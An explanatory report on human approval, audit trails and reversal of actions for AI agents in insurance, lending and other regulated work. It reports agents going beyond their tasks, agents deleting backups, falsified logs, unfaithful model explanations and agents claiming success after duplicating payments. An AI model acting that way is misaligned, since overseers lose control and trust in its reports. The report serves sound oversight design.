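Anthropic used these results to argue for a feature of its own product, and the testers were not risking their own projects. Auto mode also performed worse on mistakes from real work. In March, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

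Experienced users tend to stop approving each step. In a February 2026 study by Anthropic, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share was over 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from approval to monitoring, which may be reasonable for work they can undo. Settings may also explain part of the change. Anthropic noted that the default required approval for each action, and that users may have adjusted it to suit a preference for more independence, in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

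Agents can do damage when users skip approval or can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of damaged files or similar problems. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave too little information to judge, and some reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script contains.

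People outside software also approve many agent actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people with no software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of these overreaching actions. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, since 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of the 34 let it read their private messages.

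Attacks are even harder to notice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people do realistic tasks in areas such as hiring, healthcare and programming with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack.

Reviewers can also work hard and still miss the error. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output but did not gather the evidence that would have exposed its silent defects. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied a lot. A reviewer at the insurer could make the same mistake by carefully adding up a bill without checking whether the policy covers it.

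### Do these results apply to regulated work?

A payment reviewer should review more effectively than a programmer approving commands. The programmer wants to finish a project and sees each request as an interruption, often one of dozens or hundreds a day. Checking is the reviewer's job, and she has ten minutes for each of about 30 payments a day, all requested by someone else. If her catch rate were still as low as the testers' 13.6%, the payment limit formula would give about £4,400 instead of £1,000.

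Lending offers a closer comparison. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms. The company then assigns the application at random to a loan officer, who interviews the borrower online for about 30 minutes, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. The researchers compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's recommendations would have earned.

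On average, the officers' decisions earned more. The officers added most when they learned something the model didn't have, such as whether a borrower's family would help or why a business had been in a lawsuit. They added less at peak hours and around national holidays, when they were probably tired. They also added less when they came from the borrower's home town or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. The estimate depends on assumptions about loans the company never made on the AI's terms, but the pattern seems plausible for other financial work.

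These reviews are three times as long as the insurer's and include a conversation with the customer. The Chinese results therefore support careful review of a limited number of cases, but they don't show that a quick look at a screen would work as well.

### Which remedies work?

Asking less often isn't enough on its own to remedy fatigue. In Yan's experiment, one group set standing rules in advance, such as "never delete anything" or "ask before spending money". This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But people chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and they then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions put to them, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action. Some cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer requests, but that can't explain the whole difference. Nearly everyone in the rules group was asked about a $25 airport lounge pass, and 61% approved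 it, compared with 32% in the group that reviewed every action.

Which decisions people are asked to make probably matters more. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. The gap suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because programmers may reject a plan when they prefer another method. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for approval of a whole plan once instead of asking at each step. At the insurer, a reviewer could approve the full settlement of a claim, including repairs and car hire, and the gateway could then allow only the payments within it.

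Better evidence helps too, especially if it doesn't come from the agent. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light combining three other AI models' ratings of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the reminder and the traffic light together, so it's unclear which one helped.

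*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment that found a similar benefit from showing loan evaluators the main reasons for an algorithm's recommendation. The evaluators didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases in which to disagree, mostly ones where the reasons seemed inconsistent. Tian Lu, the researcher, warns that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

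More information can also give people false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's work raised users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suspect that this was partly because the display showed a row of green ticks, some of them incorrect. The insurer's screen should therefore show the bill and the agreed prices next to each other, without a tick marking them as a match.

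Two reviewers who work independently and each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%. The first review leaves about 0.4% of payments wrong, so a second review costing £6 is worthwhile only for payments above roughly £2,500. The benefit shrinks if the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the payment, or if each reviewer relies on the other to be careful. The insurer can hide the first decision until both reviewers have decided.

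Rotating reviewers takes few resources, though the evidence for it is indirect. The loan officers did worse at peak hours, which suggests limiting how long anyone reviews without a break. Reviewers could also spend part of each week handling claims from start to finish, so they remember how to judge a repair bill without the agent's help.

### How to tell a good agent from an inattentive reviewer

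IMDA advises companies to track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, and how long they take to respond. A low override rate or a very quick response may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But the override rate would also be low if the agent rarely made mistakes.

Suppose the insurer's reviewers refuse 0.6% of payments, or about 16 of the 2,640 they see in a month. Two quite different situations would produce this figure:

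| | Good agent, careful reviewers | Poor agent, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that are wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 60% | 10% |
| Payments refused | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Wrong payments that get through each month | About 11 | About 143 |

Seeded test cases can show whether reviewers are careful or inattentive. The insurer adds fake payments with known errors to the queue, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and sets the gateway to cancel them whatever the reviewer decides. With two tests a day, or 44 a month, careful reviewers would catch about 26 and inattentive ones about four. The tests would take only 20 minutes of reviewing a day. They also make errors in the queue more common, which gives reviewers a reason to keep looking.

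If the team catches 26 of 44 fake cases, its true catch rate could plausibly lie between 44% and 72%. Each reviewer sees only about 11 of these a month, too few to judge one person fairly. The fakes have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, including ones found in the daily samples. If every fake contains an absurd amount, reviewers will learn to spot absurd amounts and may still miss a bill for work that nobody did.

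Response times are useful for finding extreme cases. A reviewer who approves £5,000 payments in 20 seconds probably hasn't opened the photographs. But slower reviews aren't always better. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers were about five seconds faster with the display that produced the fewest wrong approvals than with the full log.

None of these measures should become a target. If managers demanded a higher override rate, reviewers could meet it by refusing good payments. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to assess its loan officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, the information officers gathered added more value and personal ties did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more damage.

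### Can human approval be the main safeguard?

Legal duties of oversight assume that people can notice a bad decision and stop it. The best argument for relying on human reviewers is that they can get information the system doesn't have. A reviewer who doubts a £2,400 bill can ring the garage and ask what work it did. The Chinese lender let its AI make every lending decision from 2021 to mid-2023 and then brought loan officers back, partly because it wanted to serve a wider range of businesses whose prospects were harder to judge from data. A named reviewer can also explain a decision to a customer and answer for it.

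Critics reply that such reviews are mostly a formality. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* treats Anthropic's 93% figure as an admission that human approval isn't working as designed. *The CASE Framework* argues more generally from the Law of Requisite Variety, a principle of cybernetics which holds that a controller can keep a system within bounds only if it has at least as many different responses as the system has ways to go wrong. It concludes that people can't match a large group of fast, unpredictable agents without help from software, so their oversight becomes "ceremonial". Ceremonial approval may be worse than none, because managers may relax other controls and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

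The argument from variety is strongest for agents with open-ended tools. An insurer can also satisfy the principle by limiting what its agent can do. An agent that can pay only approved bills, to accounts it can't change, can go wrong in far fewer ways than one that can run any command.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) puts much of the blame on design. Developers mainly measure agents by results such as speed and accuracy, and build displays around the agent's process instead of what a person needs to understand it and stay focused. If that is right, poor displays may explain today's low catch rates as much as human limits do. Hossain and colleagues' results partly support this, since better information cut wrong approvals by more than half, but a quarter still got through.

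Software can take over the checks that need no judgement. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, an automated gate cut the runs in which an agent carried out a forbidden action from 52 of 120 to 6, without human input. It also reduced the legitimate tasks completed from 104 of 120 to 100. The researchers suggest referring cases to a person when the gate lacks the evidence to decide.

Even critics of routine approval prompts, including Anthropic, want a person to check the most serious actions. IMDA also wants approval for these actions but accepts that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much people should review and how to show that their reviews work. For the insurer, four people reviewing 120 payments a day seems defensible as long as seeded tests show that they catch a good share of the errors. If the agent's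 work grew tenfold and the limit stayed the same, the insurer would need 34 reviewers and would be under pressure to give each of them less time.

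## What must the audit trail record?

A policyholder may dispute a payment a year after the motor insurer's claims agent made it. By then the reviewer who approved it may have left, and the insurer may have replaced the model, rewritten the agent's instructions and changed the payment limits. The insurer can explain the payment only from what it recorded at the time.

### Debugging logs and audit trails

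Most software keeps a debugging log to help programmers find faults. An entry might show that the payment tool ran at 10:14:07, took 212 milliseconds and returned no error. That is enough to fix a slow tool, but it doesn't show which claim the payment belonged to, who approved it or which limit applied.

An audit trail must let an outsider reconstruct a single decision from its case number alone. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) describes a customer support agent that might read a superseded policy, use a tool with wider permissions than the employee it works for, or skip an approval. The model may have followed its instructions exactly, and the logs may still be too incomplete to show what went wrong. For every document lookup, Sure proposes recording the query, who made it, the sources and their versions, and the reason for allowing or refusing access. The proposal is untested, but the list is a sensible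 minimum.

### One payment on record

Suppose the agent pays a £1,340 bill for a new bumper on claim 6120. The payment is over the £1,000 limit, so a reviewer called Tomasz has to approve it. The table shows a record that would let an outsider reconstruct the payment.

| Field | Entry for claim 6120 | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Claims agent, copy 22, with one token at 10:13 and a new one at 11:02 | Credential service |
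| Delegated authority | Priya approved the bill; the head of claims lets the agent pay approved bills | Claims system and agent register |
| Software versions | Exact model version, instructions version 31, payment tool version 6 | Application around the model |
| Policy version | Payment rules version 12, in force since 1 February | Tool gateway |
| Inputs | The bill and the claim file as they stood at 10:13 | Application around the model |
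| Tool call | Pay approved bill: claim 6120, bill 2 | Tool gateway |
| Checks | Token, approval, earlier payments and bank details passed; the amount caused a hold | Tool gateway |
| Approval | Tomasz approved £1,340 to Hartley Motors, account ending 4417, at 11:02 | Approval system |
| Values before and after | Status from "approved" to "paid"; total paid on the claim from £0 to £1,340 | Claims system |
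| Result | Bank reference number, 11:03 | Payment system |

Every entry also includes the claim number, a timestamp and a sequence number. An ordinary payment system would already record the amount and the bank reference. The model and instruction versions matter more for an agent, because a new model or one reworded instruction can change how it handles the same bill.

The approval entry includes the payee, account and amount because "approved by Tomasz" could otherwise refer to a different payment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a click on "confirm", but the separate permissions server had no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, that email disproves the claim. If the firm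 has lost the log, the right verdict is "undecidable", since the approval may have existed.

Standards for these records still lack detail. According to Zhao, a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not details such as its recipient. An insurer that recorded only those fields could show that the agent had asked to make a payment, but not who was to receive it.

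### How a hash chain exposes tampering

Anyone who can edit the trail could hide a bad payment, so many designs link the entries with hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produces the same code, and changing the data almost certainly changes the code. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the previous entry's hash.

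A toy hash chain, simple enough to check by hand, starts with 100. The hash for each entry is 7 times the previous hash plus the payment in pounds, cut to the last three digits.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £420 | 7 × 100 + 420 = 1,120 | 120 |
| 2 | £1,340 | 7 × 120 + 1,340 = 2,180 | 180 |
| 3 | £260 | 7 × 180 + 260 = 1,520 | 520 |

Suppose someone changes the second payment to £940. The recalculated hash is 780, which doesn't match the stored 180. If they also change the stored hash to 780, the third entry no longer matches, because its hash should now be 720 instead of 520. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a checker that recalculates the chain from a fixed starting value and reports the first mismatch.

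The toy version would not detect a change from £1,340 to £340, since both give the same hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

A forger with full access could still recalculate every later hash and leave a chain that looks intact. One defence is to include a secret key in the calculation. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, including deleted, reordered and forged entries. The checker caught all 500 attempts. That result is expected mathematically, and the test didn't cover an insider who holds the key.

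The other defence is to give the latest hash to an outsider. If the insurer's auditor received 520 on Friday, a rewritten chain that ends in 720 will not match it. Nor will a chain with its last entry missing, which would otherwise pass every check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, acknowledges that without an outside copy, nobody could detect a complete rewrite by someone with full access. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any log that a company runs entirely within its own systems. Even with hourly copies, entries made since the last copy can be rewritten without detection.

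### Events that nobody recorded

A hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered it. If the agent makes a £700 payment and the application fails to log it, every hash in the chain is still correct. Zhao gives a short proof using two histories that leave the same log. In the first, a person approved every payment. The second includes an extra payment that nobody approved and the agent left out of the log. An auditor who reads only that log can't tell the histories apart, so no reliable rule could use it to confirm that a person approved every payment.

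Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain would expose false log entries. They added one to a coding agent's harness, the program that runs the model's tools and writes the log. They then made the harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. A separate ledger, which recorded the traffic with the model and the processes on the computer, exposed all 28 falsifications.

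In a harder test, the researchers fixed their rules before collecting any records. Comparing each record with the ledger revealed 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or altered text raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Careful reading without a second record was much less reliable. The best AI reader flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, while a panel of people flagged 37% and 10%.

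Records can also be incomplete by accident. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, refused some of the model's tool requests and recorded neither the requests nor the refusals. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

These were short programming tasks, and the insurer has an easier job because its bank already keeps an independent record of every payment. Each night, the insurer can compare the bank's list with the trail to find payments that were not logged and logged payments that may never have happened. Notes and status changes have no such outside record, so the gateway and the claims database should each record them separately from the agent.

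### An identity-checking agent in consumer credit

Guda and colleagues describe how they built an audit trail for agents at a US consumer credit business. The agents carry out Know Your Customer checks, which lenders use to confirm an applicant's identity. One agent coordinates four others, which verify documents, fetch credit bureau data, look up the rules on bank transfers and decide whether the applicant needs extra verification. The system then recommends that the lender pass or reject the applicant, or refer the case to a person.

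The system has five rules:

- C1: every step carries the same case number.
- C2: an agent uses only the tools that its role and task allow.
- C3: every step that depends on company policy uses the version that is approved and in force.
- C4: the model receives only selected fields, with personal details removed, and never a raw document.
- C5: the case number alone is enough to recover the tools, policy, redactions and factors behind a decision.

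Before a decision takes effect, software collects the entries for the case and checks them for gaps in the numbering, a missing policy, a model call with no record of redaction, and steps that aren't linked. Any case that fails a check goes to a person.

The paper's main theorem states that this check returns "complete" exactly when the case obeys all five rules. The proof is fairly short because it assumes a great deal:

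- every tool call and model call passes through the controlled path
- the entries contain every field that the rules test
- the permission lists, the policy register and the detector for personal data are all correct
- the redaction software runs where the law allows the data to be
- nobody can alter the log.

Guda and colleagues consider the first assumption the most likely to fail in practice. If a developer's script calls a tool directly, the call leaves no entry, and the check may pass a case that broke the rules. The theorem also covers only reconstruction, not correctness, so a complete trail can document a wrong decision. A forged value in a permitted field could also go unnoticed if the outcome matches what the policy prescribes for that value.

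The agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day, and staff completed the rest within a week. The earlier mix of manual work and fixed rules had handled about 100 cases a day, with a median time of two to three days. Most applicants clearly got faster decisions, but those whose cases went to staff could have waited longer than the old median. These figures do not measure how many decisions were right.

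In one failure that Guda and colleagues report, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The agents couldn't use the new policy until a person signed it off, so they kept applying the old one and ran the extra check on applicants who no longer needed it. Internal auditors found the mistake, which the system's monitoring had missed. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to a person whenever a newer policy is waiting for sign-off. Their account is slightly confusing because it presents sign-off as both a cause of the failure and part of the remedy.

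The tool logs also had no case numbers, so an auditor who started from a refused applicant could not reliably find the lookups behind the refusal. The developers had to change every existing tool to accept a case number, then test and validate each one again. After that, auditors could reconstruct the full chain of tool calls for any case.

The last problem, which had no solution, was that the product required both a working mobile number and a working email address. About one in nine applicants had only one of them and could not enter the automated process, however creditworthy they were. Out of 90 applicants, about 10 were shut out, 64 got a same-day result and 16 went to a person. The same-day share was therefore about 71% of all applicants, compared with 80% of those who entered the process. An audit trail that starts when a case enters the system would not record the excluded 10, so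 the lender has to count them separately.

Guda and colleagues are assessing their own system, and the lender's records are confidential, so outsiders can't check these figures. Their published code runs on invented data and is not the lender's system. Their account is still useful evidence of how such a trail can fail, since they had little reason to make up failures.

### What the law adds

American lenders must be able to give accurate reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A lender doesn't have to explain how each factor counted, and the CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help. But the lender can't leave out a principal reason.

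The trail also has to show which part of the process refused the applicant. If someone passes credit scoring and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons given must come from the officer's review, even if the score used some of the same facts. The CFPB withdrew its 2023 guidance on AI and credit refusals in May 2025, but Guda and colleagues point out that the duty to give reasons is in the regulation, and that amendments in 2026 left it unchanged.

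A refusal letter can mislead by giving one true reason and omitting others. In an example from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), a family is refused public housing both because it has too much money and because it owns a suitable home, but an AI model mentions only the money. A family that followed this explanation would reduce its savings, reapply and be refused again. Arunkumar V tested 20 models on refusals with several reasons. In 92% to 99% of cases, the leading models' explanations cited enough reasons that changing the cited circumstances could reverse the decision, compared with 23% to 70% for small open-weight models. The leading models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more separate reasons.

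Arunkumar V recommends building explanations from the decision rules. A lender's software could list every rule the applicant failed and use the model only to word the refusal letter. This is harder when the refusal comes from a statistical score with no simple rules behind it. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three common tests of whether an explanation reflects a model can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A lender that relies on such a test should therefore record which one it chose and why.

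The rules for American medicines manufacturing cover the audit trail in more detail. 21 CFR Part 11 (eCFR, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, 1997) requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the time of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier value. If an agent corrects the yield in a batch record from 79% to 97%, an inspector must be able to see both figures.

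Part 11 also requires a signature to show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Each signature must belong to one individual, so an agent presumably can't sign for the quality manager. But the rule doesn't mention models or instructions, so a manufacturer could comply with its wording and still be unable to explain why the agent changed the yield.

Many records have to last much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. American lenders must generally keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant. Part 11 requires the audit trail to last at least as long as the record it describes. For a batch of medicine, that means at least a year past the expiry date, or about four years for tablets with a three-year shelf life. The insurer would be unwise to keep its logs for only six months, because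 a policyholder in England usually has six years to sue over a contract.

### Keeping proof without keeping everything

The fullest trail would include all the text the model received. For the insurer, this would amount to a second copy of its claims files, including home addresses and injury reports, in a system designed to prevent deletion. But under EU and UK data protection law, companies should hold no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. People can ask a company to erase their data, although it may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or duty.

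The simplest compromise is to record a document's number, version and hash, and leave the document in the claims system under its normal deletion schedule. The hash shows whether the document has changed since the agent read it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* applies the same idea to copies held outside the company, which contain hashes and no sensitive content. Hashes of short facts, such as dates of birth, need to include a secret key, because otherwise someone could find the date by hashing every possible one.

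The design in *aiAuthZ* allows sensitive content to be erased without breaking the chain. Each entry stores that content encrypted, but its hash covers only a digest of the content and the decision. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content, keeps the rest of the entry and adds a new entry recording the erasure. An auditor can still verify the chain and see the outcome of every decision.

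However, erasure weakens the evidence. Once the photographs for claim 6120 are gone, the insurer can prove that Tomasz approved £1,340, but not that the bumper was damaged. It makes sense to keep such material until the time limit for legal action has passed, and to delete the model's working text much sooner.

Removing personal details before they reach the model, as rule C4 does for the lender, reduces the problem. But the model then has less information about the case. Some unusual applications depended on facts outside the selected fields and had to go to staff. For separate records such as the gateway's, Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to check the claim in question and limiting who can read them.

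### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

The insurer could also ask the agent to explain each action. But like the PocketOS agent's confession, an entry such as "I paid this bill because the prices matched the agreed list" may not describe what actually led to the action, even though it looks like what an auditor wants.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' written reasoning but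 only 28.6% of their final answers, so a company that saves only the final answers would lose most of these acknowledgements.

The exact rates depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. In earlier work, Young applied three methods to the same cases and got results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Other studies reached similar conclusions using different methods. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites one that found models often keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

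Stated reasons still have some value. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked other models to predict how 18 models would answer a slightly altered question, with and without seeing each model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy without them and a perfect score. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones.

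But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and wrote that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Explanations that mislead this often can give an investigator a lead, but they can't prove why the insurer paid a bill. The gateway's record that the claim had an approved bill is much better evidence because it doesn't depend on anything the model wrote. The trail can include the model's explanation if it's labelled as the model's own statement.

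Some actions depend on judgement, and no rule can explain them. Suppose the agent reads an email containing an ambiguous sentence and records that a policyholder has accepted a repair offer. An investigator could run the recorded inputs through the same model version 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it. If the agent records an acceptance 19 times with the sentence and once without it, the sentence almost certainly led the agent to record the acceptance. This test works only if the supplier still offers that model version and the insurer hasn't erased the email.

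## How are wrong actions reversed and agents stopped?

The motor insurer can use an audit trail to identify a wrong payment by its claims agent, but not to recover the money. Whether it can recover the money depends on how soon somebody notices the error and what the insurer prepared beforehand.

### Erase, offset or neither

The insurer can completely undo some actions. If the agent marks a claim "paid" by mistake and a clerk changes it back before any other program reads it, the only trace left is in the audit trail.

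Accountants can't erase a payment, so they offset a mistaken one with a new transaction, called a compensating transaction. If the agent pays a garage's £640 bill twice, the second payment stays in the ledger, and the garage could return £640 or the insurer could deduct it from the garage's next bill. Recovering money from a policyholder is harder. English law generally lets a payer reclaim money paid by mistake, but a person who has spent it in good faith may have a defence.

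Other actions can be neither erased nor offset. If the agent enters a wrong address and the system mails a stranger a letter describing a passenger's injuries, the insurer can correct the address and compensate the passenger, but it can't undo the disclosure once the stranger has read the letter.

Irreversible actions may be common. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents can use, 203 of which change something. They rated 115 of those 203 as irreversible and only 31 as fully restorable.

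Whether an action can be reversed also depends on how much time has passed and who has relied on the record since. Suppose the agent wrongly closes a £900 claim at 10 a.m. and a reviewer approves the closure.

| When someone notices | What has happened since | What the correction involves |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes later | Nothing | Reopen the claim |
| The next morning | Overnight programs have stopped the reminders and emailed the policyholder | Reopen the claim, restart the reminders and send an apology |
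| After the quarterly accounts | The insurer has understated what it owes by £900 | Reopen the claim and correct the accounts |
| Six months later | The policyholder has borrowed £900 to repair the car | Pay the claim, the interest and perhaps compensation |

A late undo can erase other people's newer work, so it should first check what has changed. In a small set of database tests, Waghmare and Sufi used an undo command that restored the old value only if the row still held the agent's value. The command restored the old value when someone had since edited a different row. When someone had edited the same row, it kept the newer value, and a person would have to decide which value was right.

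### Preparing changes so that they can be undone

A dry run can catch a mistake before it reaches the live records, for example when a council renames a street and the agent has to correct 60 addresses.

1. The agent submits the change to the tool gateway.
2. The gateway finds the matching records and lists the old and new address for each, without saving anything.
3. The list has 412 entries instead of 60, because another town has a street with the same name.
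4. An employee limits the change to the right town.
5. The gateway applies the change, but skips any record that someone has edited since the preview.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggested that more online services offer agents such previews, which some cloud services already provided. A preview shows the effect on the insurer's own records, but not how outsiders will react.

Staging goes further by letting the agent finish a whole task before any of it takes effect. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name that applies the agent's edits to a separate copy of the files, where only the agent can see them. Messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. Software then checks the whole task and either releases everything or discards it.

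The researchers tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which harmless-looking steps combined into a harmful action, such as summarising a log that contains a password and sending the summary to colleagues. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect, while simpler defences stopped 14. The researchers built the workflows around the kind of risk that Cordon checks for, so it would probably miss some harmful actions in ordinary use. Staging also delays corrections, so a clerk at the insurer could be working from an old address while the new one waits.

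With soft deletion, the software hides a record and removes it only after a set period, perhaps 30 days. Version history keeps every earlier value, and restoring one adds a new version and leaves the mistake visible. Both methods keep personal data for longer, so the insurer needs a separate procedure for people entitled to have their data erased.

Backups are the last resort, for when the agent has damaged both the live records and their history. They should be kept in a separate account that none of the agent's credentials can reach, since the agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS deleted backups along with the data. Staff also need to practise restoring them. If the insurer copies its database every hour, a restoration could lose the records of about 125 payments, which staff would have to rebuild from the bank's list.

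### Paying once when the connection fails

If the connection drops after the agent requests a £640 payment but before the bank replies, the bank may never have received the request, may have paid already, or may still be processing it. The agent may pay the garage twice if it tries again, or not at all if it gives up.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated office tasks with failures of this kind. Before retrying, leading models told to act exactly once usually looked up what had happened to the first request. When the lookup could show this, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of trials, compared with 18% for weaker models. But when the first request was still being processed, the leading models duplicated the action 56% of the time.

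Li proves that checking first can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. If the bank will carry out a payment request in an hour, every lookup until then will show no payment, just as it would if the request had been lost. An agent that retries a lost payment within the hour will therefore also retry a delayed one, and the garage will get £1,280. The gateway's own check for earlier payments fails for the same reason.

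The solution is to attach a unique label to the request, called a request key or idempotency key. The bank records each key it has acted on. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the first result and doesn't pay again. When Li changed the simulated services so that every write accepted a key, the share of trials with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying.

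The insurer can avoid both mistakes by having the gateway create the key from the claim and bill numbers. If the insurer pays a bill in instalments, the key also needs an instalment number, or the bank will treat the second instalment as a repeat. The insurer cannot rely on the agent's own report instead, because Li's agents reported success in 90% of the trials in which they had duplicated something.

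Keys work only if the receiving service supports them. In one experiment, *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on 12 tasks in which the confirmation of a change got lost. Among trials that the model could complete when nothing went wrong, the agents recovered in 33% when only some services recognised keys and in 97% when all of them did.

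### When one step of a settlement fails

A database can group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none does. A transaction usually covers one database and lasts a very short time, but a claim settlement may take days and involve a bank, a garage and a car hire firm. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed handling such long jobs as a saga, a series of short transactions that each have a matching compensating transaction. If a step fails, software offsets the completed steps by running their compensating transactions in reverse order.

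Suppose the insurer also lets its agent book hire cars. To settle a repair claim, the agent has to commit £900 of the money set aside for the claim, book a hire car for £200, pay the garage a £700 deposit for parts and email the policyholder the repair dates. The third step, the payment, fails because the garage has gone out of business and closed its account.

| Step | Result | Offset | What remains |
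|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commit £900 | Done | Return £860 to the money set aside | Two ledger entries |
| 2. Book the hire car | Done | Cancel; the hire firm refunds £160 | A £40 fee, and the policyholder's details at the hire firm |
| 3. Pay the garage | The bank rejects the payment | None needed | A failed payment on record |
| 4. Email the policyholder | Never started | None needed | Nothing |

The reverse order matters here because the software receives the amount of the £40 fee only when it cancels the car, and it needs that amount to correct the ledger. The insurer could have avoided the fee by paying the garage before booking the car. It makes sense to put the steps most likely to fail early, and steps that nobody can offset, such as sending the email, last.

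The policyholder still has a damaged car, so offsetting everything may not be the best response. An employee might instead find another garage and keep the hire booking. A compensating step can also fail, for example if the hire firm's system is down. The software can retry the step with the same request key and, if that fails, pass the problem to a person.

Several agent systems build on sagas. One of them, SagaLLM (2025), has a language model write the compensating steps when it plans the work, according to *POLAR* (2026). A model that misunderstands the task could get those steps wrong too, so for payments the insurer would be safer with steps that its own programmers have written and tested.

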